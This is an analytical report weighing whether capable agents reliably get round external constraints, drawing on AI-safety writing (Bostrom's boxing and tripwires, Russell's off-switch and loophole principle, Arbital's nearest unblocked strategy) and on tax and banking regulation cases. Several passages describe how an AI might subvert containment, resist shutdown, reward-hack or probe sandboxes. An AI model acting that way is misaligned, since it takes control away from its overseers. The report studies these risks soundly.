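# Do capable, motivated agents reliably get round external constraints over time?

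## The claim that capable agents get round outside limits

Developers can try to stop a capable AI system from doing harm in two broad ways. They can limit what it is able to do, for instance by isolating the computer it runs on, checking its actions or keeping the means to shut it down. Or they can try to shape its goals so that it avoids harm even when nothing prevents it. Anyone who depends on someone else's conduct faces the same choice. A tax authority, for example, can audit people or hope they believe they ought to pay.

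An external constraint, such as a law, an audit or a sealed computing environment, is a limit that someone else imposes and enforces on what an agent can do or gain. "Agent" here means anything that pursues goals, including people, companies and software. Containment means external constraints on an AI system's access, actions or options. Motivation design means shaping what an agent wants so that it does not seek harmful outcomes even when it could achieve them.

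Many writers on AI risk hold that external constraints will fail against an agent that is capable enough and wants to get past them, so safety has to come from the agent's motives. Part of their argument is abstract reasoning about minds much more intelligent than human ones. The rest draws on how taxpayers, banks and other firms have behaved, which anyone can check against the record.

### Bostrom's division

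The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorts the ways of controlling an advanced AI into "capability control", which limits what it can do, and "motivation selection", which gives it goals that serve human interests. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. The philosopher John Danaher, summarizing the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains the problem with a buyer who hires an agent to view houses. The buyer can't tell how many houses the agent looked at or how hard he bargained, and the agent mostly wants his fee. Shareholders have the same problem with managers. They oversee the managers and also pay them in shares, so businesses already combine constraints with motives.

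Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing limits the AI's contact with the world, either physically (no robot arms, a metal cage against radio signals) or by restricting information, at the extreme to a text terminal that returns only "yes" or "no". Incentive methods arrange the AI's environment so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting gives the AI slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Tripwires are tests and monitors that shut the project down if the AI crosses a set limit. Each has a rough counterpart in the regulation of firms. A law that separates a bank's deposits from its trading resembles boxing, a fine is an incentive, a cap on size is stunting, and a surprise inspection works much like a tripwire.

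He finds a weakness in every one of them. A boxed AI could trick the people who operate the terminal, or use a channel nobody had thought of. The metal cage is on the list only because a processor can emit radio waves by shuffling its own electrons. Any contact with a human compromises the isolation, but without contact the AI is useless. Stunting leaves either a dumb program or one clever enough to overcome its handicap. An AI might subvert tripwires, but they could also fail without any cleverness on its part, if developers lose patience with alarms that keep halting their work and weaken the system themselves.

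The incentive methods matter here because most law works through incentives. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, which its makers hold and can destroy. The first string gives it 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. If the AI believes that misbehaving always carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next string, while cooperating carries less than 1 per cent, it will cooperate. So little value remains after the next string that no long-term plot could justify the extra risk. Bostrom still doubts that this would be safe. The AI might come to distrust the people who hold the strings, or worry about who will replace them, and take dangerous precautions. Its makers might also be unable to tell whether its work is any good.

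Bostrom expects boxing to fail eventually, writing "Sooner or later, it will out". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this line when he traces the field's doubts about boxing to strategies that humans could neither foresee nor detect. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that even a box that holds may only delay the danger, because someone less careful can build an unboxed AI that overtakes the boxed one. The guide also cites the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had not sufficiently considered simple ways of turning an AI off, such as shutting down the power station.

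### Russell's loophole principle

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell turned the doubt about containment into a general principle. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested changing the goal to fetching the coffee while not disabling the off-switch. Russell replies that the robot could follow this goal literally and still stop people from switching it off, by digging a moat full of piranhas around the switch or zapping anyone who came near.

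He compares writing a prohibition with no such gaps to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have tried and failed to do for thousands of years. An intelligent enough entity with a strong incentive to avoid tax will probably find a way. His "loophole principle" holds that if a machine is intelligent enough and has an incentive to bring something about, it is "generally going to be impossible for mere humans to write prohibitions" that stop it from doing that thing or something equivalent. He argues that the best solution to AI misbehavior is an AI that wants to defer to humans, just as the best solution to tax avoidance is an entity that wants to pay taxes.

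Russell uses an example to show how a robot could be designed to want to defer to people. A robot, Robbie, is thinking of booking a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie doesn't know what the booking is worth to her: any value between −40 and +60 seems equally likely, with an average of +10. If it books without asking, it expects +10. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. Its third choice is to explain the plan and let Harriet decide whether to switch it off. She will do so in the 40 per cent of cases where the value is negative. In the other 60 per cent the average value is +30, so asking is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18. Robbie therefore has a reason of its own to let her control the switch. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, reports this as a general result: a robot that is uncertain about human preferences never has a reason to resist being switched off, and may have a reason to welcome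 it. He also points out that if Robbie's initial assumptions rule out what Harriet really wants, more evidence will make it increasingly sure of something false, and it will stop asking. Designed motives can therefore fail, as outside limits can, and the failure may be hard to see from outside.

The loophole principle covers less than people use it for. It applies only to prohibitions put into words, which an agent can obey literally while defeating their purpose. A constraint that withholds a material or a key has no wording to exploit, though an agent may still steal the key. The comparison with tax is also weaker evidence than it seems, because tax laws have paid for many armies and roads over thousands of years despite their loopholes. The words "sufficiently intelligent" make the principle very hard to refute, because a believer can respond to any rule that has held by saying that the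 agents weren't clever enough yet.

Russell thinks that cleverness decides whether an agent gets round outside limits. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he compares switching off a superintelligent machine with beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The right squares exist, but a weaker player can't find them. In Go, though, both sides play under the same rules on an even board, while whoever writes and enforces a rule often sets the conditions in their own favour. Evidence from firms can help to settle how much that advantage is worth.

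### Firms as the test case

Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015) takes the comparison with firms further, calling Russell's problem a special case of regulation in general. Its example is a company whose managers have a duty to use investors' money wisely, and who pollute until the savings only just exceed the penalties. The fault in that case is a fine set too low rather than a loophole, and it is easier to see how to fix.

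In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues compare AI systems to companies. Society wants a company to maximise profit while obeying the law, but the company may look for loopholes, for example by using a large team of lawyers to avoid tax. It may also break the law where nobody can detect it, or try to influence the law itself. The paper compares exploiting loopholes to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a flawed statement of its goal without doing what its designers wanted. It compares influencing the law to reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the process that assigns the score.

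*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It quotes a thought experiment about an AI that has all the world's financial information and all its laws, and the goal of making as much profit as possible within the law. The AI is expected to produce a stream of new tricks, some of which nobody would ever notice because they are beyond human comprehension. The paper concludes that an approach built on sanctions "will surely fail" here. The thought experiment is weak support for "surely", because its own author offers it as a guess. The paper is more cautious about the alternative of building AI agents that regard themselves as bound by law. It says that whether anyone can do this is an open question, and that agents that game measurements would make it hard to tell a real sense of duty from good behaviour.

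In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published in September, Ajeya Cotra of the testing organisation METR called it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments. Developers can harden their sandboxes (the sealed environments in which they test agents), she said, but "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months", and if those agents have the same motivations, they will try their hardest to find holes. Cotra also co-wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

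Cotra's claim is about hardening alone, and it applies only if motives stay the same. She wants a new science that would leave models with no motive to cheat on tests, and she also wants "rules of the road" enforced uniformly and fairly. Those rules would be external constraints too, but on AI companies rather than models. So someone who expects sandboxes to fail eventually may still expect outside limits on the companies to help considerably.

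### Four claims that evidence can test

As it stands, the premise is too loose to check. It breaks down into four claims, which could be true or false separately:

1. Agents try to get round a rule when there is something to gain.
2. Their success rises with capability.
3. Their success rises with time.
4. Those who maintain the rule do not keep pace.

The agents in the first claim attempt circumvention, which means reaching the outcome that a rule's makers meant to prevent, whether by legal avoidance, concealed breach or getting the rule changed. One common form is regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm restructures an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule while its economic substance stays the same. Another exploits Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people use it as a target or a basis for control. If many agents left profitable gaps alone, that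 would be strong evidence against the claim that they try.

Capability means the skill, resources and speed an agent can use to find and exploit ways round a rule. If more capable agents succeed more often, large firms with specialist lawyers should get round the same rule more often than small firms, after adjusting for regulators' closer scrutiny of large firms. This claim matters most for AI, because without it, evidence about today's agents would not support conclusions about much stronger ones.

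Time could help agents even if they grew no more capable, since they learn, copy one another and get more tries. It could also help officials, who learn as well and can spot a trick more easily once it spreads widely.

Whether maintainers keep pace with agents depends heavily on closing time, the time between the first use of a way round a rule and its effective closure. It also depends on whether they have tools such as third-party reporting and chokepoints. Third-party reporting is information sent to the enforcer by someone other than the regulated agent, such as an employer or a bank. A chokepoint is a supplier, material or step that every route to the forbidden outcome must pass through. A rule can still hold against agents who try constantly and improve every year if its maintainers repair it faster than the agents find new holes. Showing that agents are clever and persistent is therefore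 not enough to establish the premise.

Even together, the four claims would not prove that safety has to come from motives, because motivation design might do no better under the same pressure. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view is reported in *Superintelligence 13*, argues that people trust their neighbours because they all live under the same institutions, not because they are confident that the neighbours share their values. He thinks it matters more to bring AI systems under those institutions than to get their values right.

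### When a rule has held and when it has eroded

People break almost every rule sometimes, so finding violations is little evidence of how well a rule works. We have to compare behaviour under the rule with what its makers wanted and with what would have happened without it. Suppose factories would dump 100 tonnes of waste a year without a law, the law aims to cut this to 20, and they dump 35. They exceed the target by 15 tonnes, but the law still prevents 65 of the 80 tonnes it aimed to prevent, or about 81 per cent.

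Erosion is a lasting growth in the gap between the conduct a rule was meant to produce and the conduct that occurs. If the factories dump 60 tonnes ten years later, the gap has grown from 15 to 40 and the law has eroded, though it still prevents half of the dumping it was meant to prevent. Suppose instead that the industry doubles in size, so that it would dump 200 tonnes without the law and dumps 50 with it. The gap has doubled to 30 tonnes, but the amount the law prevents has risen from 65 to 150. This also counts as erosion, but few people would call the law a failure. Judging a rule therefore requires both the gap and the amount prevented. No one can observe what would have happened without the rule, so researchers always have to estimate the amount prevented, using conduct before the rule began or similar places that never adopted it.

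Showing that a barrier has been broken at least once is also much weaker than showing that it no longer works. A barrier with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has roughly a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in fifty years, even if nobody gets better at breaking it. In that sense, "sooner or later, it will out" is true of nearly every barrier. How much a single failure matters depends on the harm. One tax evader costs the treasury very little, but one stolen bomb, or one AI system that copies itself beyond recall, could cause all the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Rules against such harms have to meet a harder test, because an average compliance rate that would be excellent for tax collection may be useless there.

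The available cases are also a skewed sample. Reporters cover breaches but not routine compliance, so a collection of famous scandals will make rules look weaker than they are. But the best concealed breaches never reach the record, so a rule may also look stronger than it is. A count of prosecutions can't correct for either bias. Random audits, physical measurements and records kept by parties with no stake in the answer provide better evidence.

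A rule has held if agents had both the motive and the means to get past it, but evidence that doesn't rest on their own word shows no lasting growth in the gap. The period must be long enough for agents to find ways round the rule and for its maintainers to respond. A rule that nobody wanted to break has not been tested. A gap that opens and then closes is a temporary failure, measured by how long it took to close. A rule erodes only if a gap stays open or new gaps open faster than old ones close. It has stopped working only when agents behave about as they would if it were repealed.

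## When getting round a rule pays, and how fast gaps are closed

Agents try to get round a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose, and economists have modelled this choice for taxpayers and banks. Whether the rule then erodes depends on how often agents find new ways round it and how long its maintainers take to close each one.

### The evasion condition

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the paper that started the formal theory of tax evasion. In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo likens the taxpayer's decision to a choice between a safe and a risky investment. The taxpayer knows what tax he will pay on income he declares, so declaring is the safe option. If he hides income, he pays nothing on it if the tax authority misses it, and more than the ordinary tax if the authority finds it.

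Whether evasion pays is easiest to work out for a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about its average gain. Let p be the probability of detection and θ the penalty per dollar of tax evaded, charged on top of the tax. An agent that evades $1 of tax keeps the dollar with probability 1 − p. With probability p it has to pay the dollar plus a penalty of θ dollars, which leaves it θ dollars worse off than if it had not evaded. Its average gain is (1 − p) − pθ, or 1 − p(1 + θ), so evasion pays when p(1 + θ) is less than 1.

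American tax penalties show how hard this is for the enforcer. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) page *Avoiding Penalties and the Tax Gap*, the penalty for fraud is 75 per cent of the underpayment. With θ at 0.75, evasion pays unless the chance of detection is above 1/1.75, or about 57 per cent. The IRS's *Accuracy-related penalty* lists a penalty of only 20 per cent for negligence, which raises the threshold to 83 per cent. Audit rates are far lower than either threshold. The IRS's *Compliance presence* reports that 6.6 per cent of 2021 returns were audited for people with incomes of $10 million or more, and 0.9 per cent for those with $1 million to $5 million.

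If p is 6.6 per cent and the penalty is the one for fraud, p(1 + θ) is about 0.12, so each dollar evaded brings an average gain of 88 cents. If p is 95 per cent, p(1 + θ) is 1.66 and the same dollar brings an average loss of 66 cents. To deter a risk-neutral millionaire through fines alone, the IRS would have to charge about 14 times the tax evaded at the 6.6 per cent rate, and about 110 times at 0.9 per cent. Few agents could pay that, so larger fines can make up for weak detection only to a point. By contrast, a 2 per cent risk deters Bostrom's AI with its secret strings of numbers, because the AI stands to lose nearly everything it values.

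An audit rate is only a rough guide to p, the probability that evasion is detected. The IRS chooses some returns by computer screening, so an evader may face a higher risk of audit than the average taxpayer, but an audit can also miss the evasion. For wages, which employers report directly, Sandmo puts p at practically 1.

Taken literally, the condition implies that nearly everyone with untraceable income should hide some of it. Sandmo shows that risk aversion limits how much a taxpayer hides but not whether he hides anything, because the risk on a small enough sum hardly matters to him. He gives other reasons why evasion is rarer than the formula suggests. People act on how likely they think they are to be caught, and there is evidence that many overestimate this likelihood. Some also dislike cheating, which he adds to the formula as a "conscience tax" that the gain has to exceed. Fear of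 an audit and a bad conscience both count against evasion in the formula, so someone who sees only that a taxpayer has paid can't tell which was responsible.

### When avoidance is legal

Legal tax avoidance carries no penalty, and the taxpayer has to report it openly to get the benefit. The taxpayer pays only for the arrangement itself. Edward Kane, an economist who studied American banking, argued that avoidance depends on this cost. In *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition* (1984), he considers a law that stops a firm from offering two products together, such as bank deposits and insurance. Offering both would save money because they could share computers and branches. The firm can get round the law, for example by setting up a subsidiary, but that also costs money.

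In Kane's numerical example, producing the two separately costs 10, producing them together costs 8, and avoidance costs 3. Getting round the law would therefore cost 11 in total, so firms obey. Better technology then cuts the cost of joint production to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2. Getting round the law now costs 9, so firms do it, even though they are no greedier and the law is unchanged. Capability can erode a rule in this way, by making avoidance cheaper. If regulators could raise the cost of avoidance from 2 to more than 3, firms would obey again. Kane thought that authorities could keep an industry in an uneconomic structure for long only where restructuring was expensive.

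### Shadow prices

Outsiders can rarely see how much an agent would gain by escaping a rule. Economists call the agent's gain from a slight loosening of a constraint its shadow price. If a factory may emit 100 tonnes of a gas and would earn $50 more by emitting 101, the shadow price of the limit is $50 a tonne. If it wants to emit only 80 tonnes, the shadow price is zero and the factory has no reason to get round the limit.

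*The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements* (Kisin and Manela, 2016) estimates this price for bank capital requirements, which set a minimum for how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners rather than from lenders. Before the 2008 crisis, banks could place assets in separate vehicles that funded themselves with short-term debt, and guarantee that debt. The banks still carried the risk, but the rules counted only 10 per cent of these guarantees, and none before 2004. Funding assets this way was slightly more expensive than ordinary borrowing. A bank that wants to maximise profit will keep using such a loophole until the last bit of capital relief costs as much as it is worth, so what banks paid for the loophole shows what the rule was costing them.

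Kisin and Manela studied 18 American banking groups that held about half of the country's bank assets. They estimated that raising the main requirement by one percentage point would have cost all 18 together about $220 million a year. For the average bank that was $14 million, or 0.4 per cent of its profits. Their deliberately inflated upper bound was about ten times higher.

These are small sums for an industry that fought hard against higher requirements. Manela suggests that the cost may have been low because banks could raise the ratio they reported without holding much more real capital. He reports that, even on cautious assumptions, regulators would have had to raise the requirement by ten points to get one more point of real capital. A low shadow price can therefore mean either that agents hardly mind a rule or that they have a cheap way round it. A high shadow price shows that the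 rule binds and that agents are not using a cheap way round it, but it also measures how much they would gain by finding one.

If rewards of this kind drive circumvention, shadow prices should rise before banks invent a new instrument and fall once they have it. Moshe Ben-Horim and William Silber tested this in 1977, and *Financial innovations in a programming framework (London Clearing Banks 1965-85)* (Vlachakis, 1990) reviews their work. They modelled a major New York bank and a group of four others as solving an optimisation problem in each period from 1952 to 1970, and calculated the shadow prices of deposits and capital. The predicted pattern fitted several innovations reasonably well, including the tradable certificates of deposit that banks introduced in 1961 under the ceilings on deposit interest, but the evidence is thin because it covers only a handful of innovations. Silber later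 looked informally at 38 new American financial instruments and thought that constraints explained more than half of them. He attributed most of the rest to new technology and changes in the law. His constraints also included market pressures and banks' own policies, so the share that came from avoiding regulation must be smaller.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A shadow price measures how strongly an agent is motivated to get round a rule, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do instead. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that if an agent is searching for the best way to reach a goal and someone bans its preferred option, the next best is often very similar, because it shares whatever made the banned option attractive. Suppose the banned option was worth 100 to the agent and the most similar permitted option is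 worth 98. The ban leaves the agent only 2 worse off, and it may prevent very little harm.

The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. As it grows more intelligent, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the legal schedule. Next it plans to research a drug that isn't on the schedule, build a separate machine that gives people heroin, pay humans to give people heroin, and advertise the drug. The programmers widen the penalty each time, and eventually the AI seems harmless. But it keeps getting more intelligent, and by the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, nobody can edit its goals any more.

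The argument applies only when three conditions hold. First, the agent must be searching for anything that achieves its goal, so that when one option is blocked it can try similar ones. Second, there must be too many options for anyone to list. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a player who wants to avoid the centre can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Third, the people writing the rule must be unable to define exactly what they care about. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because checkmate has a complete definition. Chemistry and finance lack such complete definitions, but a rule about who may hold a particular physical key comes much closer to having one.

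Arbital cites human behaviour as support. When people expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of a law, banning a profitable scheme often leads to another that falls just outside the ban. The article concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for an algorithm. It proposes listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not do. A law that lets pharmacies sell only approved medicines works this way, so a chemist who invents a new drug gains nothing until a regulator approves it. The drawback is that such a list also blocks useful things nobody has yet thought to approve.

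The programmers in the story are editing what the AI wants, not constraining it from outside, so the story shows a failure to design motives by patching. The AI would search for gaps in an outside prohibition in the same way. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer motives to constraints, but it does count against long lists of exceptions in either. In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a system built to maximise something, minus penalties for known bad outcomes, "looks totally doomed", but he took this as a reason not to build AI that way rather than as an obstacle for every design. The article's author suspected that other designs would turn out to contain the same kind of search. Developers can at least choose among designs, whereas a bank regulator has to deal with profit-seeking firms as they are.

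### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Kane's best-known idea, the "regulatory dialectic", describes what happens over many rounds of banning and avoiding. He borrowed its form from the philosopher Hegel. In Kane (2011), *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, a rule (the thesis) provokes avoidance and lobbying (the antithesis), and the conflict between them produces a new rule (the synthesis), which starts the next round. His main example is the Basel accords, a series of international agreements on bank capital. Banks began avoiding the first accord at once, partly by moving loans into vehicles off their balance sheets. New rules followed only after a long delay, often under pressure from a crisis, and set off more avoidance.

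A cycle like this could go on forever without weakening the rules, but Kane expects regulators to lose ground because they respond more slowly than banks. *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (Kane 1981) proposes that bank managers on average adapt more efficiently than the managers of the agencies that supervise them. As technology and markets changed faster and became harder to predict in the 1960s and 1970s, banks responded more quickly and regulators more slowly, until innovation could overwhelm the traditional forms of regulation. Kane's 1984 paper attributes the difference to incentives. The agencies are run by political appointees, who usually serve for short periods, face political constraints and have no profits to protect.

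Kane offered the difference in speed as a hypothesis to explain two decades of American banking, so it needs testing on other periods. He expected regulation to be overwhelmed when the environment changes quickly and unpredictably, which leaves room for rules to last in calmer industries. AI changes faster than banking did in the 1970s, so his theory suggests that rules on AI are less likely to last.

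A regulator can be slower than the banks it regulates without the rule eroding. If it always takes two years to close a loophole that banks found in two months, there is a gap, but the gap doesn't have to grow. It grows only if the delays lengthen, banks find loopholes more often, or each loophole does more damage.

### How many gaps are open at once

A small model makes this exact. It is original to this report, not taken from Kane, and its numbers are invented. Suppose agents find ways round a rule at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, and the maintainers take an average of *L* years to close each one. The average number open at any moment is then *aL*. If agents find one every two years (*a* = 0.5) and each lasts two years on average (*L* = 2), that average is 1. Because the finds are random, they sometimes bunch together and sometimes leave stretches when none is open. The Poisson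 distribution, the standard formula for random events like these, gives the share of time with at least one open as 1 − e^(−*aL*), which is 63 per cent when *aL* = 1.

| Found per year (*a*) | Years open (*L*) | Average number open | Share of time with at least one open | Chance that agents find at least one within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 86% | over 99.9% |
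| 1 | 1 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 12% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 10% | 39% |

If agents become twice as good at finding ways round a rule, the share rises to 86 per cent. If the maintainers also close them in half the time, it returns to 63 per cent. Growing capability therefore weakens a rule only if the product *aL* grows. But maintainers can't shorten *L* indefinitely, because investigations, court cases and new laws take time. If *a* keeps doubling every five years while *L* stays at two, the share rises from 63 to 86 to 98 per cent within a decade.

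The model treats every open gap as equally harmful, but the use of a gap often spreads as agents copy one another. Suppose every gap stays open for the same time, and its use grows steadily until it is closed. Halving that time then cuts the damage from each gap to a quarter. If agents also find twice as many gaps, the total damage still falls by half. Quick repair is therefore worth more than the table suggests when harms spread by imitation.

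### Small repeated harms and a single irreversible one

Unlike the others, the last column of the table does not depend on how fast the maintainers close gaps. With *a* at 0.5, agents are 99 per cent likely to find at least one way round within ten years, whether the maintainers take two years or three months to close it. Only a lower rate of finding ways round reduces this likelihood.

A tax can still work when people keep finding loopholes. If each open loophole costs the treasury 2 per cent of its revenue and one is open on average, the treasury still collects 98 per cent of what it should. A rule against small, repeated harms should therefore be judged by the average harm its open gaps allow, which maintainers can keep low by closing gaps quickly.

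For a rule against a single irreversible act, such as stealing a nuclear weapon, the stricter test is in the last column. The chance of even one breach in ten years stays within 1 per cent only if agents find a way round the rule no more than about once in a thousand years.

Closing gaps quickly still helps if the act takes time. Suppose a thief who finds a way past the guards needs another six months to get the weapon out, and the guards have the same chance each day of discovering and closing the gap. If closing takes two years on average, 78 per cent of gaps last long enough for the theft, and with *a* at 0.5 the chance of a successful theft within ten years is 98 per cent. If closing takes one month on average, only about 0.25 per cent of gaps last long enough, and the chance falls to about 1.2 per cent. Maintainers can therefore protect against an irreversible act without making gaps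 rare if they notice intruders early and the act has many slow steps, but not if the act takes seconds.

### When ways round run out or multiply

The calculation so far assumes that agents keep finding new ways round a rule at the same rate forever. Suppose instead that a rule has only ten ways round it, that each has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered per year, and that every repair is permanent. At first agents find about one every two years, as before. After twenty years fewer than four remain undiscovered, and after fifty years fewer than one. If each gap takes two years to close, the share of time with a gap open has fallen to about 8 per cent by year fifty. Such a rule gets stronger with age, so judging it by its first decade would be much too pessimistic. More capable agents would find the ten sooner, so a gap would be open more of the time early on and less of the time later.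 They could also use ways round that were not feasible before, as the AI in the heroin story does each time it becomes more intelligent. The number of ways round may therefore be finite for agents of a given capability but grow as they improve.

Repairs can also create new gaps, because an amendment adds definitions and exceptions. Kane thought that each round of new rules would bring more avoidance. If half of all repairs open one new gap, which agents find immediately, the average number of open gaps doubles from 1 to 2, where it stays, and the share of time with at least one open gap rises from 63 to 86 per cent. If each repair opens more than one new gap on average, the number grows without limit. With 1.2 new gaps per repair and a closing time of two years, it grows by about 10 per cent a year. Closing gaps twice as fast raises this to 20 per cent, so maintainers would do better to replace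 the rule with a simpler one.

A long record of the gaps found in a rule and the repairs made to it can help to distinguish these cases. If the gaps are running out, agents should find fewer as the rule ages, provided they keep looking just as hard. If repairs are creating new gaps, discoveries should cluster soon after each amendment and exploit the wording it added.

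## Moving money or activity outside a rule's scope

A rule has to specify what it applies to, such as a kind of contract, a kind of firm or a country. An agent can often do much the same business through one the rule doesn't cover. This is the simplest form of regulatory arbitrage, because the agent doesn't have to hide anything or dispute the rule's meaning.

American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2013) describes CDARS, a network of more than 3,000 institutions that splits a large deposit among many banks. A single depositor can insure up to $50 million this way by using 200 banks, each of which stays within the limit.

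Banks and companies have moved money or activity on a far larger scale to get round American ceilings on deposit interest, international rules on bank capital, and taxes on profits.

### Ceilings on deposit interest

In 1933 Congress banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw without notice, and told the Federal Reserve to cap the interest on savings and time deposits. The cap became known as Regulation Q. Its supporters thought banks had competed too hard for deposits in the 1920s and then bought risky assets to cover the interest they had promised.

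The cap on savings rates hardly mattered for its first quarter-century. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) reports that banks could pay up to 2½ per cent on savings in 1936, when Treasury bills (short-term loans to the government) paid less than ¼ per cent. In 1955 the cap was the same and the bills paid 1¾ per cent. Banks had almost nothing to gain from evading the cap, so their good compliance in 1955 was not evidence that the rule was strong. Inflation then pushed market rates up. Treasury bills paid nearly 5 per cent by 1966 and around 14 per cent in 1981, when a bank could pay only 5¼ per cent on an ordinary savings account. At the 1981 rates, a saver with $10,000 in such an account earned about $875 a year less than Treasury bills would have paid.

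Some banks technically obeyed the cap but competed with free toasters, umbrellas and cheap cheque-writing. Large depositors could do better by moving their deposits abroad. A Eurodollar deposit is a dollar deposit held outside the United States. Suppose a company has $1 million and the cap stops its New York bank from paying the market rate. The company puts the money in the bank's London branch, where the cap doesn't apply, and the branch lends it to the head office in New York. The company earns the market rate, and the head office can use the $1 million, which it now owes to its own branch. Carlson and Wheelock (2016) explain in *Near-Money Premiums, Monetary Policy, and the Integration of Money Markets* that these deposits were at first exempt from reserve requirements too. Those requirements forced banks to keep part of their deposits as cash or at the Federal Reserve, where they earned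 nothing.

The St. Louis Fed (2022) estimates that the Eurodollar market grew from $75 billion in 1964 to $264 billion in 1969, measured in 2020 dollars. Regulation Q was only one cause. The American government was also trying to limit dollar outflows, British rules of 1957 had pushed London banks towards dollar business, and some eastern European governments feared that the United States would confiscate assets they held there. But Carlson and Wheelock found that Eurodollar rates rose relative to Treasury bills when Regulation Q's cap was binding, which suggests that banks wanted more of these deposits at those times.

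The Federal Reserve partly closed the gap in October 1969 by making banks hold reserves against what they owed their foreign branches. It never capped the interest on Eurodollar deposits, and instead lifted the cap on large domestic deposits in two steps. When the Penn Central railway company went bankrupt in 1970, frightened investors stopped lending to other companies. The Federal Reserve then suspended the cap on large certificates of deposit with terms under 90 days, so that banks could raise money to lend to those companies. It suspended the cap on longer-term certificates in May 1973.

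Small savers couldn't open an account in London, and the cap still applied to their deposits. From the early 1970s, money market funds gave them a way around it. A fund pooled small sums, bought Treasury bills and large certificates of deposit from banks, and passed on the interest. It worked much like a bank account, because it kept the price of a share at $1 and let investors write cheques. But in law it was an investment, so Regulation Q didn't apply. The funds held about $4 billion at the end of 1977 and about $186 billion four years later, according to the Investment Company Institute, their trade body.

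Banks mostly kept obeying the cap while this happened. Carlson and Wheelock cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of banks were paying at or near the ceiling on savings and small time deposits for much of the mid-1970s. Checking only banks would have made the rule look successful. But the rule was meant to stop institutions from competing for savers' money with higher interest, and that competition had moved to firms the cap didn't cover.

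Congress could have extended the cap to the funds, as it had done in 1966 for savings and loan associations, which lent mainly for housing. But support for the rule was already weakening. In the early 1970s, a presidential commission had recommended gradually ending most of the controls, and large banks wanted repeal, though small banks and housing groups mostly resisted it. According to Federal Reserve History, the decisive argument was that the cap hurt small savers, because wealthier ones had already escaped it. A 1980 law phased out the ceilings by 1986, and a 1982 law let banks offer accounts at market rates straight away. The ban on interest for demand deposits, which by then affected only businesses, lasted until 2011.

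Avoidance helped to end Regulation Q by making it unfair as well as ineffective. It's less clear that avoidance would have ended the rule if the government had been determined to keep it. By the late 1970s the Federal Reserve wanted the rule gone, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when regulators still believe in a rule.

### How banks kept the risk and shed the capital charge

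Basel I (1988), the first Basel accord, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. An ordinary company loan counted at its full value, so $100 million of such loans needed $8 million of capital. A bank could hold less if it passed the risk to someone else, which was reasonable because the capital is there to absorb losses.

The vehicles that Kisin and Manela used to estimate the cost of capital requirements were conduits. A conduit typically held loans and securities that ran for three to five years. Its debt, called asset-backed commercial paper, mostly fell due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) collected the reports on all 938 conduits that Moody's rated between 2001 and 2009 to find out whether the risk had left the banks.

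Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed it, and the capital charge depended on how the bank worded the guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors regardless of what the assets were worth, so regulators treated the assets as if they were still on the bank's books. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay them only if the assets weren't in default. American regulators thought this covered a temporary shortage of cash, not bad loans, so at first they required no capital for it.

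Banks then defined default so that it would nearly always come too late to matter. The usual trigger was a downgrade below investment grade, or a rise in late payments past a set level. Ratings and late payments both changed slowly, while the paper fell due within days or weeks. When bad news arrived, investors could decline to buy new paper. The assets weren't yet in default, so the bank had to pay the investors in full and was left with the bad assets.

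The table shows $100 million of loans under each treatment. From July 2004, 10 per cent of that amount counted towards the charge, so the charge is 8 per cent of $10 million. The 5 per cent loss is an assumption.

| $ million | Loans on the bank's books | Conduit before July 2004 | Conduit from July 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Borrowed money behind them | 92 | 100 | 100 |
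| Capital the bank must hold | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bank's loss if the loans lose 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
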